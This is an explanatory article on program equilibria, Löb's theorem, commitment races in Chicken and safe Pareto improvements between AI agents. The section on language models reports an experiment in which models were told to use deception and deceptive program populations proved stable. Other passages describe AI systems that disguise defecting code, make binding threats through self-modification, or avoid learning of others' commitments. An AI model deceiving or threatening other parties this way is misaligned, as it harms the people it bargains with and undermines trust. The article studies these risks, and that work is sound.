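The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S. Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove S itself. A system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because we might expect a reliable system to prove it for every statement. For example, a reliable system can't prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", because it could then also prove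 that 0 = 1.

Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself. The system can prove this conditional from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then S is true."

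1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. From L and the fact that L has a proof, the system can derive S. So S has a proof too.
3. By assumption, if S has a proof, then S is true. So if L has a proof, S is true.
4. But that is exactly the sentence L, so the first three steps have proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and by step 3, S is true.

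The system can carry out all of these steps itself, so it proves S. It never has to follow an endless chain in which one program proves something about the other's proof about the first.

The same argument can lead to defection if the programs act on proofs of defection instead of proofs of cooperation. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because Löb's theorem makes their defection provable, even though CupodBot seems more trusting than FairBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another of the same length. So the two programs must take opposite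 actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects while CupodBot cooperates, and FairBot gets a payoff of 5.

One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with unconditional cooperators. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails, and in an inconsistent system every such search would succeed.

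No program, not even PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program Rowena submits, Colin could have written one that cooperates with every program except hers.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described cannot be run, because no computer can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that the other program will cooperate. This limit might seem to bring back the original problem, since a short proof has no room for a long chain of reasoning about the other program's reasoning.

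Critch's version of Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots with large enough budgets cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with budget k cooperate. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For an efficient proof system, f needs to grow only somewhat faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits in k. FairBot searches proofs of up to k characters, which is far more than the theorem requires.

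The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold. Checking every proof is also infeasible, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of just 100 characters. A practical version would have to find the right proof much more directly.

### Running the other program

Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Running one is easier. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes ε-grounded FairBot, or the grounded program for short. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. This resembles tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

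Suppose Rowena and Colin both submit it. Her program may run his, which may run hers, and so on, but each run has a probability ε of stopping the chain. If N is the average number of runs, counting the first, then

N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, so N = 1/ε.

With ε equal to one third, a chain has three runs on average, and about one in 3,300 has more than 20 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both players always get a payoff of 3.

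Colin might do better with another program. All that matters is the probability d with which it defects against Rowena's. His program receives the same input in her simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave differently in the two, although any coins it tosses may land differently. Rowena's program defects only if it runs a simulation and the simulated program defects, so it cooperates with probability c = 1 − (1 − ε)d. Colin's expected payoff is

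(1 − d) × 3c + d × [5c + 1 × (1 − c)] = 3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is at most one third, neither of the terms after the 3 can be positive, so he can't gain by defecting, however often he does it. If ε is larger, he can gain by defecting occasionally. Checking only programs that always defect would miss this for ε up to one half, because they get 1 + 4ε, which is then at most 3. With ε at 0.4, for example, always defecting gives Colin 2.6, but defecting one time in six gives him about 3.02. The limit of one third depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022) notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that it rises to two-thirds if a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

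A very small ε lets errors build up along the chain. Suppose that a program copying a cooperative result mistakes it for defection 1% of the time. The probability x that a program cooperates then satisfies x = ε + (1 − ε) × 0.99x. Programs cooperate 98% of the time when ε is one third, 92% when it is 0.1, and 50% when it is 0.01. The best choice is therefore close to the limit, provided the players are sure of the payoffs.

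### What simulation can't do

The grounded program can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with two players. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Rowena has $3 and can keep it or send it to Colin. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and he either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose her program runs his once and sends the money only if his returns the $4. If his program keeps everything a quarter of the time, hers still sends the money three times in four, and he gets $2.25 on average instead of the $2 he would get by always returning $4. But if her program runs his twice and sends the money only if his returns the $4 both times, keeping everything a quarter of the time earns him only $1.69. Running his program twice causes no loop, because his can return the $4 without running hers. Cooper and colleagues show that running it twice sustains a fair exchange,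 whereas even their generalisation of the grounded program can't.

With three players, programs may never halt. If each runs both of the others, every run can start two more, and with ε at 0.1 the process has only a one-in-nine chance of finishing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number T, the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game. If T is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates the earlier rounds by running all the programs on shortened versions of its own random sequence. The simulations are at most T levels deep, so they always finish, and the program can respond to the whole imaginary history.

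If all the programs can read the same random sequence, this method can achieve any payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than her minimax payoff. It can't do this without a shared sequence, because the programs may not notice a deviation at the same time. For example, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, or the first pirate can try to run off with 14 and leave the others nothing. If both of the others hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop her. Suppose her program runs off three times in four. The other two programs each detect this independently, with a probability of at most three-quarters, so they both hire a lawyer at most nine times in 16. She gets 10.75 on average, which is more than her equal share of 10. If they punish her by running off themselves, she still gets about 10.66.

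Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain the equal split without shared randomness if they must still halt when one player deviates. This problem does not arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as a simple three-player prisoner's dilemma. In those games, punishment does not require two players to act at once.

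### Different programs and unequal computers

The table shows what Rowena's program gets against four kinds of opponent. A reworded copy does the same thing as her program but has different code.

| Rowena's program | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grounded program, ε = 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

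All of these except CliqueBot also cooperate with one another. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows this for FairBot and the grounded program with another use of Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded program either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot's move. So a proof that the grounded program cooperates would imply that it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Because the grounded program sometimes cooperates even with a defector, PrudentBot must be changed slightly to accept opponents that defect against a defector with high probability rather than always.

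FairBots don't need to use the same axioms to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot that assumes arithmetic is consistent can cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent. Both only need to be able to use the proofs of some common system that covers the argument, which is a much weaker requirement than sharing a reflective oracle.

FairBots don't need equal computing power to cooperate. Critch proves that FairBots with different computing budgets cooperate once both budgets exceed a threshold, if each program also allows extra proof length for a longer opponent. A larger budget doesn't let one FairBot exploit another. If one program's budget is too small, it finds no proof and defects. The other then can't prove that the first cooperates, so it defects too.

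But equal budgets may prevent mutual cooperation when one program's cooperation depends on a failed search. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. Against FairBot it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that this search fails, and a proof that a search of k characters fails may need more than k characters. Whether that proof fits within FairBot's budget depends on an open question about the length of proofs. A FairBot with a large enough budget would find it, so a more powerful program would recognise a cooperative opponent that a near-peer may miss.

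Players might also reach cooperation gradually, by switching to programs that earn more. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight programs, including FairBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Mutual defection was an equilibrium, but every population they drew at random ended in full cooperation. FairBot sometimes took over, but it usually survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which earn just as much when nobody defects. This makes the equilibrium weak, since the payoffs don't prevent unconditional cooperators from becoming common enough for defectors to exploit. PrudentBot, which wasn't among the eight, would stop unconditional cooperators from spreading by defecting against them.

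### Seeing only part of the code

So far each program has received the other's real and complete code. If Colin could show Rowena a FairBot and then run a program that defects, he would get 5. A simulation fails in the same way if the other program can tell that it is being simulated.

Duclaux and colleagues consider games in which each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but takes whatever action she likes. They show that the only outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomises are then the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Testing a program before the game doesn't help if it can behave differently outside the tests. Partial information supports cooperation only if it reveals something about what the program will do.

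They also measured how much information about an opponent is enough for cooperation. A program receives a probability for each of the eight programs its opponent might be. It cooperates if the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with add up to at least a threshold they call caution. They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. When the information reflected how programs behave and caution was 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, 14% transparency was enough, while programs that required certainty needed 100%.

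These thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen, and partly on the answer to the open question about proof lengths. A designer who wanted to cheat could also add a ninth program that looked like FairBot but defected. Even so, the sudden jump shows that a small loss of information can eliminate the cooperative equilibrium altogether, rather than make cooperation slightly rarer. Agents that see no code at all may still cooperate if they have a reliable signal of how similar they are.

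### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote almost all the programs in this literature by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. In the first test, models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Mistral Small, a much smaller model, scored 40% when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step. Models did worse on strategies that randomise.

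This is an easier task than playing the game, because an opponent that always cooperates doesn't read anyone's code. In a second experiment, two copies of the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs that received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game. Each copy then saw the results and the other's program and wrote a new one, for ten generations. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing of three instructions: maximise your payoff, do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, or do so using deception where it helps. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the coin game, in which players move around a grid and gain 1 for each coin they take but lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour.

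Agents of every type generally did best against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first generation and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. The models still reacted to each other's code, but they did so between generations, when they rewrote their programs.

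Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these results approximate program equilibria, which seems too strong because the simulation compares only three instructions, without searching for a program that would beat the winners. The ten rounds also let programs cooperate by responding to past moves, as tit-for-tat does, without reading any code. A one-shot game would better test whether language models can cooperate by reading each other's programs.

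## Chicken between agents that predict each other

Programs that read each other's code can make cooperation an equilibrium. In some games, though, the players disagree about which equilibrium is best, and predicting each other can make this problem worse. The standard example is Chicken, which biologists call hawk–dove. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going ("dare").

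| | Colin: swerve | Colin: dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Rowena: dare** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Colin swerves, Rowena gets 4 by daring and 3 by swerving. If he dares, she gets 0 by daring and 1 by swerving. Each player therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the game has two pure equilibria, both strict, in which one player dares and the other swerves.

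Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium. If Colin dares with probability q, Rowena expects 4(1 − q) from daring and 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q from swerving. These are equal when q is one half. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium each player dares half the time. They crash a quarter of the time, and each expects 2. They would get 3 each if both swerved, but that isn't an equilibrium, since either could get 4 by daring.

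A mediator can help here, though not in matching pennies. Suppose it picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with equal probability, and tells each player only their own action. A player told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to dare or swerve, so she expects 2 whether she swerves or dares and has no reason to disobey. A player told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so daring is her best choice. If both obey, each gets about 2.67 on average.

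The pure equilibria also remain stable when the players are fairly unsure what the other will do, because Rowena should dare as long as she thinks Colin is less than 50% likely to dare. Reaching one of these equilibria is harder, since each player wants to be the one who dares.

### The value of being predicted

In matching pennies the better predictor wins, but in Chicken the better predictor can get the lower payoff. Suppose Colin can predict Rowena perfectly and best-responds to his prediction, and she knows this. If she swerves, he will dare and she will get 1. If she dares, he will swerve and she will get 4. So she dares, and he gets 1.

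His predictions needn't be very good for this to work. If he is right with probability r, Rowena expects 4r from daring and r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r from swerving, so daring is better whenever r is above one half. At 90% accuracy, she expects 3.6 from daring and 1.2 from swerving.

A crude program that always dares is very easy to predict, so it does well against any sophisticated opponent that gives way to it. A reader's comment on Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) calls this program HawkBot and points out that if Rowena expects Colin to swerve against HawkBot, she wants to turn herself into HawkBot, and he wants to do the same if he expects her to swerve. A player who swerves against HawkBot is therefore open to exploitation, but can avoid it only by daring and causing a crash when the opponent is HawkBot.

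### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this gives agents a reason to commit themselves as early as possible. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how those consequences came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect others to give in, so whoever commits first can control what the other does. In Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both throw theirs away before noticing what the other has done, they crash.

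Such a race to commit can leave both players worse off. Suppose Rowena and Colin each get one chance to commit to daring before they play, and they decide simultaneously. If only one commits, the other finds out and swerves. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2 to each. When Colin commits with probability c, Rowena expects 4(1 − c) from committing and c + 2(1 − c) from waiting. These are equal when c is two-thirds, and each player then expects only 1.33. Adding still earlier chances to commit lowers this further.

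| Chances to commit before playing | Probability of taking the first chance | Probability of a crash | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 25% | 2 |
| One | 67% | 47% | 1.33 |
| Two | 73% | 56% | 1.09 |
| Three | 74% | 59% | 1.02 |
| Very many | 75% | 60% | 1.00 |

With many chances, each player expects no more than she would get by giving way at the start. The table describes the equilibrium in which both players behave alike. In other equilibria, one player always commits and the other always waits, but near-peers have no obvious way to decide who commits.

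These players at least understand the game and know each other's probabilities. Kokotajlo is more worried about agents that commit before they have learned that much. Kokotajlo argues that all agents would gain if everyone thought longer before committing, but each one gains by committing sooner. Even a capable agent, which might be expected to see the danger and choose a better commitment, may therefore commit while it still knows too little to choose well.

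Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code, and that some AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo describes the essay's claims as weakly held and doesn't say that disaster is the likely outcome. The argument shows that better prediction doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that predicts another has committed has a reason to give way.

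### Who comes first?

In this argument, "first" refers to the order of influence, not the order in time. Suppose Rowena chooses on Monday and Colin on Tuesday, but on Monday she correctly predicts that he will dare, so she swerves. His choice has influenced hers even though he made it later.

In *Logical Time*, Demski (2018) describes this kind of order with an example from chess. A player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose several moves later, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game depends on the imagined one, so it comes later in logical time, even though the imagined game was never played. An agent that predicts another is likewise trying to be later than the agent it predicts. Two agents that predict each other are competing to be later, although in Chicken each would rather be earlier. In a Nash equilibrium each player responds to the other, so on this view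 each comes after the other and logical time forms a loop.

Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and doesn't try to define it formally. One simple model is a program that proves theorems in order of proof length, shortest first. But stronger axioms can shorten a proof, so reasoners with different axioms may put the same theorems in a different order.

The order is clearest when one agent is too simple to model the other. HawkBot, for example, comes first against anybody. Near-peers such as Rowena and Colin are harder to order because each one's reasoning includes a rough model of the other, so neither is wholly earlier or later. A commenter on Demski's essay asked when agents would have a reason to use compatible notions of logical time. In Chicken they have a reason not to, since each agent gains if both accept an order that puts it first. If each acts on the order it prefers,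 they crash. A shared reflective oracle would avoid this by selecting an equilibrium for them, but agents with separate origins can't count on sharing an oracle.

A difference in computing power doesn't necessarily determine the order either. Demski notes that a fairly limited reasoner can learn to predict a much more powerful one by studying similar agents in similar situations, if the powerful one behaves consistently. Two agents that learn about each other this way more or less approach a correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, that equilibrium could be the mediator's scheme or one in which the same player always gives way.

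### Refusing to reward the commitment

Some decision theorists reply that a sensible agent wouldn't let anyone profit from such a commitment. Suppose Rowena thinks the fair outcome is 3 each. When she finds that Colin has committed to daring, she swerves with a probability of slightly less than ¾. He then expects slightly less than 4 × ¾ = 3, so he would have done better to cooperate. She expects about 0.75, compared with 1 if she always swerved and 0 if she never did, so deterring him lowers her expected payoff by only about 0.25.

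Rowena's policy deters Colin only if he knows it when he decides, or at least thinks most players have one like it. Suppose that players with this policy swerve 70% of the time against a committed opponent. Committing then earns Colin an average of 2.8 against them and 4 against players who always swerve. If more than one in six of the players he might meet always swerve, he does better to commit than to accept 3. If he then meets Rowena, her policy can't influence him because he has already committed, and they still have a 30% chance of crashing.

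The players also need similar ideas of what is fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to resist and punish bullies, but disagree about which demands count as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain. When the two systems meet, they are locked into a war.

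The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose Rowena and Colin have to divide 100 units of a resource, Colin can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player two-thirds of their maximum, so Rowena gets 66.7 and Colin gets 33.3. If she insists on 66.7 and he insists on 50, each thinks the other is bullying them.

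Giving way at random makes such disagreements less harmful. Rowena could accept Colin's demand for 50 slightly less than two-thirds of the time, so that he gets no more than 33.3 on average. They would then fail to reach a deal roughly a third of the time instead of always. But Colin may be just as determined not to reward her standard, and there is no way to tell from the policy which of them is right.

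### Choosing a policy before learning anything

An updateless agent chooses in advance a policy that covers everything it might later learn. It picks the policy that looks best given its initial beliefs, and follows it even when another action would now be better. An updateless Rowena could adopt the policy of daring no matter what she learns about Colin. Finding out that he had committed wouldn't make her swerve, so he couldn't gain by making sure she found out.

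Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in a comment on Soto's essay that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, because it reacts to information only in ways that its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that the same problem arises when the agent decides in advance which information should affect its actions. If its actions depend on what the other player does, it can avoid crashes but others can exploit it, whereas if they don't, it can't be exploited in this way but may crash. Which policy is better depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

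Suppose Rowena thinks there is a probability y that Colin will respond to her policy, and that otherwise he will dare regardless. If she dares regardless, she gets 4 if he responds, because he will swerve, and 0 if he doesn't, so her expected payoff is 4y. She could instead be flexible, swerving if he is certain to dare and otherwise agreeing that both will swerve. She then gets 3 if he responds and 1 if he doesn't, so her expected payoff is 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y. Daring regardless is better for her if y is above one half.

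| Rowena's initial estimate of y | Dare regardless | Stay flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.2 |

If both players start at 40%, they stay flexible and each get 3, but if both start at 60%, they crash. Neither estimate is foolish, and players who start at 60% can't avoid the crash by learning more, since they have already decided not to act on what they learn. Updateless policies avoid a crash only if the players' initial beliefs about each other lead to compatible policies.

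Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto doubts that intelligence alone would be enough, because the task gets harder as the agents improve. A better Go program is more likely to beat a person, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents may find more reliable ways to cooperate, but they may also find cleverer ways to get a larger share. This objection is strongest for near-peers, where any improvement in one agent comes with a similar improvement in the other.

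Another commenter suggests a compromise in which agents remain updateless about what they observe but respond fully to their own calculations, so they would never have a reason to avoid thinking longer. Soto answers that this works well if everyone does it, but an agent that expects others to respond to their own calculations may still see a chance to exploit them by committing early.

### Conditional commitments

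Players who can read each other's code can make swerving conditional, instead of always daring or always swerving. Rowena could submit a program that swerves if Colin's program will swerve against it, and dares otherwise. If Colin submits the same program, and both can establish what the other will do, they get 3 each. If he submits HawkBot instead, he gets 0. Mutual swerving is therefore an equilibrium between these programs, although it isn't one when the players choose their moves directly.

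But HawkBot paired with a program that gives way to it is also an equilibrium, so the players can still fail to coordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two people whose AI assistants choose a meeting time. Both people get 0 if the assistants choose different times.

| Slot both assistants choose | Rowena | Colin |
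|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Rowena might think that Colin's program will probably insist on slot 2 unless hers always chooses slot 1, in which case his will give way. That would be a sensible program for him to write, because it exploits programs that yield and avoids a clash with programs that can't. Her best response is a program that always chooses slot 1. If Colin reasons the same way, his program always chooses slot 2, so they never meet, and neither program uses its access to the other's code.

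Timing causes a further difficulty. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. An agent may also deliberately avoid finding out. In the Center's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, an agent can choose before bargaining whether to open or close the channels through which it learns of commitments. Conditional commitments can therefore prevent a crash only if each player expects the other to check her commitments before locking anything in, and to have set a condition that she is willing to meet.

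### Safe Pareto improvements

All these replies depend on the players having compatible expectations about who should get what. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to reduce the damage when they don't. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the players interact that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have played. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would go to war over some territory, but could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have, without the destruction. The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld first proposed in unpublished work in 2016.

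An ordinary agreement can fail even when crashes are likely. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that each driver may sincerely expect to dare while the other swerves, so each expects 4 and sees no reason to accept 3. Even a driver who doesn't expect this may claim to in order to get a better deal.

One solution is to replace the game with another that has the same structure but better outcomes. Two games have the same structure if we can turn one into the other by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. The method assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. The players then don't need to agree on how they would have played the original game.

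But no such replacement exists for the game of Chicken above, even if the players can pay each other. Both swerving already gives the highest possible total, 6, so neither player's payoff of 3 can rise without the other's falling. Any rescaling must therefore leave 3 unchanged. Shrinking the other payoffs towards 3 would lower the 4, and stretching them away from 3 would lower the 1 and the 0, so the crash can't be made any less bad for the players.

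Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by bringing in an outsider. Suppose the players agree that both will swerve on the road regardless of what they write, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff they would have received if they had acted on the written choices. Anything left over goes to an outsider who has bought the right to it.

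| Slips | Rowena | Colin | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say swerve | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only Rowena's says dare | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Colin's says dare | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Both say dare | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the outsider expects the players to follow the mixed equilibrium, the right is worth ½ × 1 + ¼ × 6 = 2. The players can sell it for 2 and keep 1 each, whatever is written on the slips. Each then expects 3 instead of 2, and nobody crashes.

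Each player has to believe that the other will write down what he would have done on the road. To protect this belief, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the outsider can't influence them, and that they don't learn anything about each other from the price. The scheme also requires that money can replace the losses, which is a demanding assumption for a real crash.

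DiGiovanni and colleagues use renegotiation instead. Each program contains a default, which is what it would have done without renegotiation, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes. If both programs can renegotiate, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both rules select the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, the assistants could replace a clash between slots 1 and 2 with slot 3.

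A player loses nothing by adding renegotiation if she is sure that the other player won't punish her for it, meaning that his program will treat hers just as it would have treated her default. But the two players may prefer different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program accept a set of outcomes, which can depend on the set the other accepts. They show that players then have no reason to refuse an arrangement that guarantees each the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome (one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other). The result also requires each player to be sure that the other won't respond to her larger set by withdrawing offers she would have preferred.

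In both the meeting example and Chicken, the guarantee is 1 for each player. In Chicken, that is better than a crash but no better than giving way. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players may fail to do better than the guarantee.

A guarantee can also backfire if the players take it into account when choosing their defaults. If a crash gives each driver 1 instead of 0, daring is at least as good as swerving whatever the other driver does. Both might then always dare and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would have got from the mixed equilibrium. To prevent this, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that agents should reduce the harm from conflict but commit to bargain as if it were unchanged. Each player then has to trust that the other's default hasn't become more aggressive, which may be hard to check because nobody sees what the default would have been without the guarantee. The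 Center also warns that AI systems, or the people involved in their decisions, might lock in incompatible commitments before adopting the improvement.

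## Similar agents that treat their own choice as evidence

Thinking alike hurts players in Chicken, where each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. It can help in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who make the same choice get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. In the extreme case, Rowena and Colin are copies of the same deterministic program and receive the same input, so they will choose the same action, and they can know this without simulating each other.

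Most similar agents aren't exact copies. Suppose Colin will match Rowena's choice with probability s, whichever action she takes. If she cooperates, she expects 3s. If she defects, she expects s × 1 + (1 − s) × 5 = 5 − 4s. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when s exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. When s is 90%, she expects 2.7 if she cooperates and 1.4 if she defects. When s is 60%, the figures are 1.8 and 2.6.

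Near-peers aren't necessarily similar in this sense. Two equally capable agents from different designers may often choose differently, while a small model and a large one from the same developer may nearly always choose alike.

### Evidence and causes

Decision theorists disagree about whether Rowena should act on these figures. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that one chooses it, so it recommends cooperating when s is above 5/7. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Rowena and Colin choose separately, so her choice doesn't cause his, and defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever he does. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, even against an exact copy.

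She can do this while accepting that s is 100%. She agrees that if she cooperates, Colin will turn out to have cooperated too. But she regards this as a fact about their common design, which her choice reveals but doesn't change. An evidential theorist points out that pairs of copies who reason her way get 1 each, while pairs who reason evidentially get 3 each. The causal theorist answers that nobody chooses which pair to belong to, and that in either pair a player who defected alone would have got more.

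The philosophers' version of this dispute is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that contains a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds the small sum, but people who take both usually find the closed box empty. Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players has nearly the same structure, because each player acts as the other's predictor. Functional decision theory, proposed more recently by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also recommends cooperating with an exact copy, because it treats both choices as the output of a single calculation.

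### A noisy measure of difference

The dispute disappears if we ask what a designer should do, because the design of one agent can causally affect the other's behavior. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, two players each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma. Neither program can read the other's code, and each receives only a number that is a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ.

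In the paper's main example, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Cooperating then gives the other player 3, and defecting gives oneself 1, whatever the other does. Each player submits a threshold between 0 and 1 for her program. The program receives the true difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if this sum is no greater than her threshold. The two programs' errors are independent.

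If both thresholds are 1, the true difference is 0, neither program ever sees a number above 1, and both always cooperate. Suppose Colin keeps his threshold at 1 and Rowena lowers hers to 1 − d. The true difference is now d, so his program cooperates with probability 1 − d. Hers cooperates if d plus the error is at most 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d as long as d is at most one half. Her expected payoff is

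3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d

so she loses by lowering her threshold.

| Rowena's threshold | Her program cooperates | Colin's program cooperates | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is therefore a strict equilibrium, and it tolerates small mistakes. If Colin accidentally submits 0.99 while Rowena submits 1, he expects 2.99 and she expects 2.95. Under CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, a mistake that small would end cooperation altogether.

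This tolerance depends on the noise. If the programs received the exact difference and Colin's threshold were 1, Rowena could submit a threshold of 0.25. The difference of 0.75 would be below his threshold but above hers, so his program would cooperate, hers would defect, and she would get 4. With exact measurements, the only cooperative equilibrium among these programs has both thresholds at 0, which again means cooperating only with an exact copy.

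The result also depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 5, as in the original dilemma, Rowena can raise her expected payoff from 3 to 3.125 by lowering her threshold to 0.75. The highest threshold that both players can use in equilibrium with these payoffs is two-thirds. Each program then cooperates two-thirds of the time, and each player's expected payoff is about 2.56. The distribution of the noise matters too. If errors are normally distributed, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a lone defector gets 3, the paper shows that the equilibrium threshold can't be above the most likely error, so each program cooperates at most half the time.

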